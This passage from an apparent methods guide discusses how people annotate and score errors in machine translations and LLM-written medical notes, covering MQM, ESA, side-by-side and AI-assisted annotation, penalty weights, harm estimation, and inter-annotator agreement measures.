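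Some of Kocmi and colleagues' annotators complained that the documents were too long. But Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that annotators spent slightly less time per segment on longer documents, probably because they had to get used to a new subject less often. Annotators also sped up as they worked, mostly during the first 15% of their segments, which is another reason to vary the order of the systems' texts.

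Many annotation tools don't let people return to earlier screens. With these tools, an annotator who realises at the tenth text that a term is wrong can't mark it in the first nine. It seems better to allow corrections and save both versions, so that analysts can see what changed.

### MQM and ESA

ESA leaves out MQM's error categories and adds a score. For each segment, the annotator follows these steps:

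1. Highlight every stretch of the translation that has a problem.
2. Label each one minor or major. A major error changes the meaning, for example, and a minor one may be a fault of grammar or style.
3. If something is missing, highlight a special tag at the end of the text.
4. With all the marks in view, score the segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect).

ESA ranks systems by the average of these scores, whereas MQM calculates its scores from the marked errors. Kocmi and colleagues relied on the annotator's score because adding up penalties makes long segments look worse than short ones of the same quality, and because one mistake can produce several marks. In one example, a system translated "entered", in the sense of going in, with a German verb for entering data. The right verb needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two errors.

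They tested both protocols on English-to-German translations from 2023, using an earlier set of WMT's MQM annotations as the standard.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per paragraph | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Pairs of systems ranked as in WMT's MQM | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 76% | 56% |
| Texts that scored lower with a planted error | 78% | 86% |

ESA took about a third less time than MQM and ranked the systems equally well. When the researchers calculated scores from the ESA marks instead, the ranking was less accurate. But the MQM group had experience with MQM, while the ESA groups were translators or bilingual speakers, so neither the time saved nor the less accurate ranking can be attributed to the protocol alone.

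The annotators worked quickly and marked few errors. The MQM group marked 0.53 errors per segment and the two ESA groups 0.45 and 1.00, compared with 3.37 in WMT's own MQM annotations. The 34 seconds are therefore a poor estimate of how long a thorough search takes. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that ESA annotators were more consistent than MQM annotators when they repeated the work two months later, but one of the two correlation measures favoured MQM.

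In the planted errors, random words replaced part of the translation. Annotators often lowered the score without marking the random words that had presumably made them do so. ESA seems a good choice for ranking systems, but its marks aren't a complete list of errors. Someone who needs a complete list for repairs should ask annotators to mark every error and allow more time.

### Marking two translations side by side

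Kocmi and colleagues showed one translation at a time. Song and colleagues tested side-by-side MQM, in which annotators mark errors as usual but see two translations of the same text together. The same three professionals judged each translation in both layouts.

| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English to German | 45% | 79% |
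| Agreement between annotators (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The first two rows concern errors that occur in both translations. If an annotator marks such an error in one translation and overlooks it in the other, the other system looks better than it is. Showing the translations side by side made this much less common. The marks can still be wrong, since an annotator can also copy a mistaken mark from one translation to the other.

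Consistency also rose for translations that the annotators never saw together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards. Practice may also have contributed, because the annotators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, with other projects in between.

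For Chinese to English, the side-by-side layout also changed which errors people marked. The total fell from 13,275 to 9,779, mostly because annotators marked far fewer minor style and fluency errors, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Annotators had earlier filed some of these under style or terminology, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked before. For English to German, the errors marked changed little. Side-by-side MQM took about 20% more time per translation, which seems worthwhile when accuracy matters most.

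### Showing three or four translations at once

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) extended ESA to several translations per screen and rewrote the instructions. Scores go up in steps of five, and each range has a description based partly on how much work the translation still needs. A score of 85 to 100 means the translation needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means it needs substantial revision, and 0 to 20 means someone has to translate the text again. Annotators work through a short tutorial and can return to earlier screens.

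The researchers first compared the old and new instructions by showing annotators one translation at a time. With the new instructions, the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 11% longer. The researchers tested the descriptions, the tutorial and the new scale together, so the results can't show which of them helped.

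In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten English-to-Japanese translations of each text, including a human one, with one to four on the screen.

| Translations on the screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Average difference between two annotators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

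The researchers recommend showing three translations at once, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one and gave the lowest disagreement. Part of the time saving may come from less thorough marking, since annotators marked about a fifth fewer errors and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. News took about half as long with three translations as with one, but social media posts took just as long. Six annotators said the most translations they could handle at once was between two and four.

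Average scores were also about four points higher with three translations on the screen than with one, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. An evaluator who changes the layout between two studies therefore can't conclude from a higher score that the systems improved.

Seeing several translations together could bias the scores in other ways, and the researchers tested three:

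- **Position.** Scores hardly differed between the first and last translation on the screen.
- **Similar neighbours.** Annotators might find more errors in a translation when the ones next to it contain the same errors. Scores moved by about a point at most, sometimes up and sometimes down.
- **Stronger neighbours.** A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared with better ones. With three on the screen, the drop was 0.6 or 1.4 points, depending on how the researchers measured the neighbours' quality.

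The researchers consider the last effect negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems. That isn't true of the top two systems, which were only 0.6 points apart with three translations on the screen. Choosing the neighbours at random, as this study did, spreads the effect evenly, but a new system always shown next to the market leader would be at a small disadvantage.

WMT adopted this approach for its 2026 competition. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' report as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. The evaluation is "dynamic" because the organisers planned to show output from weaker systems less and less often as results came in. This saves experts' time for comparing closely matched systems, but it gives developers of weak systems fewer marked errors to learn from.

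*In the Blind* (2026) analyses the data that WMT released. Annotators marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items from 48 systems, and labelled about half of the errors major. Like other ESA data, the marks have no categories, so developers have to sort the errors themselves. The study shows that evaluators can collect such annotations in many languages at once, but not whether annotators would have marked more errors if they had seen one translation at a time.

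### Going over the marks a second time

Annotators miss errors in any layout, and a second look can recover some of them. In re-annotation, the annotator opens a text that already has marks and can delete, change or add to them. *MQM Re-Annotation* tested this on news translations. Three professionals first marked each document separately. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also corrected marks made by a program. None of the three knew where the existing marks came from.

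| What annotators did, as a share of the existing marks | Own marks | Another person's marks | A program's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | about 48% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

The ranges cover the two language pairs. Annotators added far more marks than they deleted, even when the existing marks were their own, so a second pass mainly helps by finding missed errors.

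To check whether the marks had also become more accurate, the researchers compared annotations from groups who hadn't seen each other's work. For English to German, two people who had each made one pass agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, in 57% of cases. Agreement rose to 66% after both sets of annotations had a second pass. For Chinese to English, it rose from 53% to 57%. Since the groups couldn't have influenced each other, their marks had probably moved closer to the real errors. Reviewing one's own marks also helped, though generally a little less than having a colleague review them.

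A second pass means paying for more expert time. Annotating more texts may be a better use of that money when the goal is to rank systems, but the second pass seems better for discharge summaries, where a single missed omission can do harm.

### Starting from a program's marks

A program can also do the first pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, people who started from a program's marks generally agreed better with the two-pass human annotations than people who started from scratch. They also took 12% less time on Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less on English-to-German ones. Quality therefore improved without taking more of the annotators' time, at least with experienced professionals and two reasonably good programs.

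In their AI-assisted version of ESA, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had GPT-4 mark possible errors. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored each segment. They took 52 seconds per segment, compared with 58 for ordinary ESA, and the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The fall in time per error overstates the improvement, because most of the additional marks came from GPT-4 and the translators left them in place. GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment and the final annotations had 1.63, compared with 0.45 in ordinary ESA.

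The correlation between annotators' scores also rose, from 0.38 to 0.53. Unlike the groups in *MQM Re-Annotation*, these annotators all started from the same marks, so their agreement may have risen only because the program influenced them in the same way.

The program left 24% of the segments unmarked, and annotators added nothing to 88% of those. The researchers took this as evidence that the program misses few errors. They calculated that skipping the unmarked segments would save nearly a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. But annotators may have added nothing because an unmarked segment looked safe. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, professionals added about twice as many errors as the program had marked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* tested two such programs, which found only 33% to 44% of the errors its translators marked. Skipping unmarked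 segments may be acceptable for ranking systems, but it is risky for finding rare serious errors.

The program may also favour translations from models related to it. GPT-4 was among the translation systems in the AI-assisted study, and it ranked first both with the program and with the annotators who started from the program's marks. Its translations may have been the best, but it is safer to mark errors with a model unrelated to any of the systems under test. The researchers also warn against using such annotations to judge automatic metrics, because the annotations would favour the metric that supplied the first marks.

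### Planting errors to test for over-trust

An annotator who trusts existing marks too much can go wrong in two ways, by keeping false marks or by overlooking errors that have no mark. Evaluators can test for both by planting cases with a known answer. The invented Note B from the consultation about chest tightness might reach the annotator like this:

| Words in Note B | Mark on opening the note | What a careful annotator does |
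|---|---|---|
| "about a month" | Incorrect statement, minor | Keeps the mark |
| "Allergic to penicillin" | Hallucination, major (planted) | Deletes the mark, since the patient mentioned the allergy |
| "Sleeps well" | None (the evaluator removed it) | Adds a mark, since nobody discussed sleep |

*MQM Re-Annotation* tested the first kind of mistake. In one document per language pair, the researchers added false marks, labelled major, to one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Annotators kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few annotators raised these averages. The medians were 8.8% and 13.5%, but one annotator kept 78.8%. That figure is too high to be explained by added marks falling on real errors that the original annotators had missed, though a few may have done so.

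In the AI-assisted study, researchers tested the second kind by replacing part of a translation with nonsense and leaving it unmarked, while keeping the program's other marks. Annotators marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% in ordinary ESA, so the program's marks didn't stop them from reading the rest of the text. But they gave the damaged version a lower score in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% in ordinary ESA. They made about as many corrections at the end of the job as at the start, which suggests that their trust in the program didn't grow over time, though they could have trusted it too much from the beginning.

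The planted cases in these checks should look like real ones, because random words test only whether somebody is reading. A second expert should check the answer key, as with a test for candidates. Analysts have to remove planted cases before calculating results, and the evaluator should look at each annotator separately, since an average can hide one person who accepts everything. Evaluators should use planted cases sparingly, because they can change how people work. Annotators accepted 84% of the program's marks in documents just before a check and 73% in documents just after it.

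### Choosing annotation software

Software limits which of these designs an evaluator can use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free tool for evaluating translations. The tool supports ratings, MQM, ESA and marks supplied by a program, and can show several translations of a whole document together. It provides tutorials and attention checks, and annotators can redo a text without erasing their earlier answers. WMT used it in 2026.

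Zouhar and Kocmi asked five researchers to set up a small translation study in Pearmut and four other tools. Setup took an average of 11 minutes in Pearmut and 19 to 25 minutes in the others. All five researchers succeeded with Pearmut and with Label Studio, a general-purpose tool, but two failed with Appraise, which WMT had used before, two with Potato and one with Factgenie. Zouhar and Kocmi developed Pearmut and compared the tools on the task they had built it for. The general tools may do better for other kinds of text, and the researchers rated Label Studio slightly easier to customise.

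In a second test, ten bilingual annotators marked similar numbers of errors in Pearmut and Appraise, at about the same speed, but found Pearmut clearer and less tiring. The main reason to choose one tool over another is therefore whether it has the features a study needs. For example, annotators checking consultation notes may have to play a recording, mark missing facts in the transcript or tick them off on a list. Before hiring annotators, the evaluator should annotate a few texts in the tool, export the results, and check that the file records every span, severity and correction.

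## Turning marked errors into a score

Annotation produces a list of errors, which an evaluator has to reduce to a few numbers to compare systems or decide whether one is good enough to use. The same texts can rank in opposite orders depending on which numbers the evaluator uses, as the two invented notes from the chest tightness consultation show. Note A leaves out the penicillin allergy, which is a major error. Note B mentions the allergy but contains three minor errors.

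| Summary | Question it answers | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per text | How many corrections does the text need? | 1 | 3 |
| Errors per sentence | How dense are the errors? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Errors per 1,000 words | How dense are the errors, whatever the sentence length? | 67 | 150 |
| At least one major error | Will the reader get a seriously faulty text? | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum (major 5, minor 1) | How bad are the errors in total? | 5 | 3 |
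| Estimated harm | What could happen to the patient? | Allergic reaction | Very little |

Note A scores better on the plain count and on errors per 1,000 words. The notes tie on errors per sentence, because Note B has three sentences and Note A has only one. Note B scores better on the last three measures, which take severity into account.

Counting errors per sentence or per 1,000 words allows a fairer comparison between texts of different lengths, but it also rewards padding. If Note B had three more sentences, all correct, its rate would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, although the doctor would have the same mistakes to fix and more to read. Omissions fit badly into these rates because the missing words aren't part of the text. Dividing omissions by the number of facts the text should contain makes more sense.

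The share of texts with a major error is easier for a buyer to use. A hospital that produces 500 notes a week and knows that 4% contain a major error can expect about 20 such notes a week. But this measure counts a note with one major error the same as a note with five, and longer texts have more chances to contain one.

### The MQM formula

A weighted sum gives each error a number of penalty points and adds them up. Freitag and colleagues set these weights for MQM:

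| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (whole segment too garbled to mark) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the average of its annotators' point totals, and a system's score is the average over all its segments. A perfect segment scores 0. The worst possible score is 25, because annotators mark at most five errors per segment. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) still call this the standard formula in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*.

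Suppose one annotator finds a major mistranslation, two minor grammar errors and a minor punctuation error in a segment, for 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 points. If a second annotator marks only the mistranslation and a third marks nothing, the segment scores (7.1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 4.0. Averaging limits the influence of one strict annotator, but it also reduces the penalty for a real error that some annotators overlook. For rare and dangerous errors, it seems better to have another expert confirm the error and then count it in full.

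Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by experiment. They kept minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 (the MQM standard recommended 10). For each weight, they resampled the annotations to see how much the ranking of systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. That is a good reason to use it in a translation competition, but it doesn't show that readers mind one mistranslation as much as five clumsy phrases.

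Minor punctuation errors count for less than a full point because quotation marks and spacing rarely change the meaning, and a program can easily correct them. This low weight has a large effect. Punctuation made up 20% of the errors marked in English-to-German translations but less than 2% of the machines' penalty points. Tohoku, the best machine system, had about five times as many penalty points for punctuation as the human translations. If minor punctuation errors had counted as a full point, Tohoku's score would have risen from 2.0 to roughly 2.6, putting it behind OPPO and eTranslation at about 2.4. A publisher with nobody to correct the punctuation might prefer that ranking.

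### Choosing the weights and varying them

In this example, Note A has one major error, a missing allergy, and Note B has three minor errors. If a major error adds *w* penalty points and a minor error adds 1, Note A scores *w* and Note B scores 3. Note A is better if *w* is below 3, Note B is better if *w* is above 3, and they tie if *w* is 3. Annotators can establish that the allergy is missing, but whether that is worse than three minor errors is a value judgement, which the people who will use the texts are best placed to make. Before the study, the evaluator can ask several of them how many minor errors they would accept to avoid one major error.

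The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to find a weight that favours the preferred system. The evaluator should then recalculate the scores with several other weights, such as 1, 3 and 10 for major errors, which requires no new annotation, and report any change in the ranking of the systems. Reiter lists as one advantage of MQM that its formula is easy to adapt to different uses. Readers can recalculate the scores themselves only if the evaluator publishes the number of errors in each category and at each severity.

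Rankings based on many texts can be much less sensitive to the weights than a comparison of two notes. Freitag and colleagues published enough figures to recalculate the English-to-German scores with a major error worth 1 or 10 points, if a garbled segment still counts as five major errors. The best four translations and the worst one keep their places. The five systems in between have similar scores, and some of them change order or nearly tie. The weights matter little here because translations with more major errors generally had more minor ones too.

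The weights matter more when systems are close in quality. Almaghout and colleagues observe that the ranking of the best translation systems increasingly depends on minor errors, yet annotators agree less about minor errors than about major ones. A low weight for major errors therefore makes a close ranking depend on minor errors that annotators dispute, while a very high weight makes it depend on a few rare major errors. If the order of two systems changes within a reasonable range of weights, the evaluator should report that the study doesn't show which is better.

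Whatever the weights, enough trivial errors will outweigh one dangerous error. If a critical error counts five times as much as a minor one, six awkward phrases outweigh a tenfold overdose. At 100 to 1, it takes 101 phrases. Critical errors therefore need their own count and limit, so that good grammar can't offset them.

### Percentages of different things

The error rates that Asgari and colleagues report for medical notes look very low. They used GPT-4, now an old model, to write notes from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock ones from the collection that Moramarco and colleagues also used. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to test different prompts and ways of producing the notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error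 counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share judged major | 44% (84) | 16.7% (286) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Average major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

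The last two rows come from dividing the totals by the 450 notes. The average of 0.82 major errors per note is less reassuring than the published rates. There are also nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the published omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. Comparing the two rates directly is misleading because they have different denominators. The omission rate is also low partly because the transcripts include greetings and small talk, which a note should leave out.

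The share of errors judged major has yet another denominator. In an earlier version of the paper, Asgari and colleagues reported the 286 major omissions as 0.5% of transcript sentences instead of 16.7% of omissions. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which fits the figures for a single error. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors, so a hospital that wants to prevent harm would gain more from reducing omissions.

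The overall rates don't describe any one product either. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, and its 25 notes contained 72 major errors. With the best prompt, 25 notes contained two major errors. One of the 18 experiments used notes written by clinicians.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops this kind of software, and they describe their best results as better than human performance. They base this on a comparison of the major errors in their notes with all the errors, including minor ones, that Moramarco and colleagues counted in doctors' notes. When minor errors are included for both, the best prompt still has fewer, about 2.3 per note compared with 5.2 in the doctors' notes, but the two studies used different annotators and different rules for counting errors. Asgari and colleagues also had their own clinicians write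 notes and assessed them in the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

The team also measured the improvement on largely the same consultations it had used to revise its prompts, so some of the gain may not carry over to other patients. A final test on new consultations would give a more trustworthy error rate.

### Estimating harm

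Asgari and colleagues estimated clinical risk by adapting a method for assessing medical devices. They rated how often an error occurred and how much harm it could do, then used a table to look up a risk score from 1 to 5.

| How often the error occurs | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
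| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Minor" covers inconvenience or a slight injury to one patient, "major" includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" includes several deaths. These definitions are more informative than a plain severity label because the assessor has to say what could happen and to how many people.

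The table also contains value judgements. If a system leaves out a dangerous allergy in 5% of notes, which could kill a patient, and gets the duration of a symptom slightly wrong in 95%, both errors score 3. An evaluator who disagrees should change the table before using it.

The method considers how often the error occurs, but not how often it leads to harm. A patient may mention the allergy again, or a pharmacist may find it in an older record. Estimating how often this happens would require data from real use. Small samples are another problem. One note in 25 is already 4%, so an error can only fall in the "very low" row if it never appears in the sample, and an error that never appears in 25 notes could still occur in about 11% of all notes.

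Some studies ask experts to rate the harm that each error could do. The average of these ratings is an unreliable score because a system can improve it by adding trivial errors. In the UCSF study of discharge summaries, for example, the average didn't reflect the LLM's larger number of errors.

### The share of answers with a serious problem

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, counted faulty answers instead of errors. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and some kind of issue in 81%.

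The journalists rated each answer on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing and context instead of marking error spans. For each criterion, they chose no issues, some issues or significant issues, and they described the problems in a comment. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Significant issues were most common in sourcing, where they affected 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

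The 45% answers a question that matters to readers, which is how often they will get an answer with a serious problem. But it depends heavily on what the study included:

- **The assistants.** Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The average for the other three was about 34%.
- **The questions.** Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.
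- **The criteria.** An answer fails if it has a significant issue on any criterion, so adding a criterion can raise the share but never lower it.

The share of faulty answers also doesn't show how bad each one is. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio programme as a factual source, altered a quotation and linked to an unrelated video. That answer counts the same as an answer with one wrong figure. Since nobody marked the individual errors, analysts can't weight them differently later.

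The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They reduced the risk of bias by hiding the assistants' names from the reviewers and having a second team check every significant issue. The second check removes false alarms, but it doesn't find problems the first reviewer missed.

The 45% for news answers is a share of whole answers, while Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% for medical notes is a share of sentences, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. The two figures therefore don't show that medical notes are about thirty times as reliable as news answers. If the 370 major errors in those notes had been distributed at random, about 56% of the notes would have contained at least one. The true share was probably lower, because the errors were concentrated in the experiments with the worst results. The two studies also defined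 serious errors differently, so their results wouldn't be fully comparable even with the same denominator.

### Whether fewer errors make a text more useful

An error score is a substitute for what users care about, such as how much work a text saves them. For consultation notes, the evidence that the two are related comes from Moramarco and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.80 between errors and correction time, though part of that correlation comes from the study's design. When the two types of error were taken separately, the correlation was 0.77 for omissions and 0.54 for incorrect statements. The researchers suggest that typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one.

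The weights should therefore depend on the score's purpose. If the aim is to save doctors time, an omission should probably carry more weight than an incorrect statement. If the aim is to protect patients, the opposite may be right, since the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study judged a much larger share of hallucinations than of omissions to be major. The same annotations can support both scores, and the evaluator should state the purpose of each.

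The generated notes had twice as many errors as the doctors' notes (10.5 compared with 5.2) but took only about 40% longer to correct. Part of that time probably went on reading, which even a perfect note requires. Halving a system's errors may therefore save users much less than half their time.

Editing time is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021), a small pilot, correcting a generated note was nearly always faster than writing one from scratch, but one physician worried that it took more mental effort. A short editing time can also mean either that the note was good or that the doctor was careless, because an overlooked error adds no editing time even though it may harm the patient.

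### Merits that earn no points

The best score under a penalty formula is zero errors, so two error-free texts tie even if one is much better written. When Moramarco and colleagues' doctors could comment freely on the generated notes, 21 comments were praise, for example for covering the whole history in a logical order. The error counts did not reflect these strengths. They also missed some faults, because they covered only incorrect statements and omissions. The most frequent comment, made 93 times, was that a note repeated itself, and another 38 comments were about statements in the wrong order.

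A formula may even penalise something readers like. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data, additions were one of the few categories in which human translators lost more points than machines. The researchers suggest that translators sometimes add words to make a sentence read better. An evaluator who cares about such qualities should measure them separately, for instance by asking readers to rate clarity, and shouldn't subtract merits from errors, because a pleasant style could then cancel out an error such as a wrong dose.

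### When real people use the system

A low error score on test texts doesn't guarantee good results in practice. Reiter, in *There are many types of human evaluation!*, gives the example of the note-writing system that Moramarco worked on. When doctors used it in real consultations, it did not work well for some kinds, usually the more complex ones. The mock consultations in the error study were short and covered common topics, so they were unlikely to reveal this problem.

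The gap was larger in a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), where LLMs did much worse with members of the public than with written scenarios. According to Reiter, the LLMs also did well when another LLM played the user. Testing with simulated users therefore gave false reassurance, even though it looked more like a conversation.

Error annotation could detect part of this problem if the texts came from conversations with real people and the annotators knew the facts of the case. Suppose a user with chest tightness doesn't mention that it comes on when walking, and the system recommends rest. An annotator who sees only the conversation may find nothing wrong with the answer, but one who knows the whole case can mark that the system failed to ask an important question.

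Even then, the annotations wouldn't show whether the user understood the advice or followed it. Where the stakes justify the cost, the evaluator can have users do the real task, such as deciding whether to call an ambulance, with a small sample of the annotated texts. If people make poor decisions after reading texts with good error scores, the evaluator can look for the cause in those texts and conversations. The cause may be an error that deserves more weight, or a problem the error scheme doesn't cover.

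## Measuring agreement and estimating missed errors

Two doctors who check the same notes can find different errors and so arrive at different scores. Evaluators can measure this disagreement by having two annotators mark the same texts separately and comparing the results. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both annotators missed.

### What two annotators can agree on

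Two annotators can agree about one thing and not another, so each kind of agreement needs its own measure.

| What the annotators may agree on | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Whether a sentence or text contains an error | Cohen's kappa |
| Where the error is | F1 for overlapping spans or shared characters |
| Its category or severity | F1, counting only marks with the same label |
| The total score | Krippendorff's alpha |
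| Which of two texts is better | Pairwise ranking agreement |

F1 is twice the amount that the annotators share, divided by the sum of what each of them marked. It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their marks are identical. Suppose two doctors mark the invented Note B from the chest tightness consultation:

| Error | Doctor 1 marks | Doctor 2 marks | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong duration | "about a month" (13 characters) | "a month" (7) | 7 |
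| Wrong activity | "walking to work" (15) | "to work" (7) | 7 |
| Invented statement | "Sleeps well" (11) | Nothing | 0 |

Doctor 1 marked three spans and Doctor 2 marked two, both of which overlap Doctor 1's, so F1 for spans is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.80. Doctor 1 marked 39 characters and Doctor 2 marked 14 of the same characters, so F1 for characters is 2 × 14 ÷ (39 + 14) = 0.53. Character F1 is lower mostly because the doctors began their highlights in different places, which makes little difference to anyone correcting the note. The character F1 in *MQM Re-Annotation* also gives only half credit for characters on which the annotators disagree about severity.

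Kappa is for yes-or-no decisions and, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians checked 228 sentences from LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. One clinician marked 12 sentences as hallucinations and the other marked 6, with 4 in common. They agreed on 218 sentences, or 95.6%, mainly because most sentences had nothing wrong with them. If they had marked 12 and 6 sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 92.4%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement: (95.6 − 92.4) ÷ (100 − 92.4) = 0.42.

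F1 for the hallucinations is similar, at 0.44, but F1 for the sentences that the clinicians accepted as supported is 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Evaluators should therefore calculate F1 for the errors, and readers should check which of the two F1 scores a study reports.

When errors are rare, one or two decisions can change kappa a great deal. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two people recorded whether notes mentioned each of 17 symptoms and signs. They agreed on 79% to 98% of the notes, depending on the feature, yet kappa was low or even negative for some rare features. Publishing the raw counts, as Bedi and colleagues did, lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

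For total scores, Krippendorff's alpha compares the differences between annotators' scores for the same text with the differences between all scores, regardless of text. Unlike a correlation, it falls when one annotator is stricter. Suppose one annotator gives three notes 1, 2 and 3 penalty points, and another gives the same notes 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because both put the notes in the same order. Alpha is 0 because their scores for the same note are as far apart as scores picked at random.

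Annotators can also reach similar totals by marking different things. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students mark hallucinations in 100 LLM-written summaries for patients. Alpha for the number of hallucinations per summary was 0.83, but F1 for the marked words was only 0.44, and 0.27 when the category also had to match. Reporting only the alpha would make the annotators look much more consistent than they were.

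Pairwise ranking agreement is the share of text pairs for which two annotators agree on which text is better or that the two are equal. It doesn't correct for chance. If ties are rare, two annotators who guessed would agree on nearly half the pairs, so the 57% that *MQM Re-Annotation* found for English-to-German translations after one pass is weaker agreement than it looks.

### How often professionals agree

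Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement in WMT's 2023 MQM annotations, in which three annotators separately marked errors in each English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. The researchers also gave four language models the same instructions and compared the models' marks with the annotators'. The table shows F1 between two annotators, and between each model and the annotators.

| What had to match | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
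|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping span | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
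| Segments with no errors | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

If two annotators each marked ten errors, an F1 of 0.51 means only about five would match. Annotators agreed less about minor errors than major ones, and hardly at all about several rare categories, such as currency format (0.04) and register, or level of formality (0.00). They also rarely agreed that a segment had no errors. The segments were long, averaging 144 words in English, so one annotator could nearly always find something to object to.

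WMT's 2025 annotations for 14 language pairs used the simpler ESA protocol, and F1 was 0.45 for overlapping spans and 0.32 for major errors. Agreement on errors was no better than with the more complex protocol, but the texts and annotators were different, so this isn't a direct test of the two.

Three of the models came close to the human figure for major errors, but all four did much worse on minor errors and punctuation. These figures don't show the best a model can do, because Almaghout and colleagues turned off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS, and stronger models were available by late 2026.

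Agreement on total scores was also low. By convention, an alpha of at least 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions, and the 2023 annotations fell well short of that threshold. In a separate collection covering 70 language pairs, people reached the threshold in only a few cases, including Russian to English. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic for a task as difficult as MQM.

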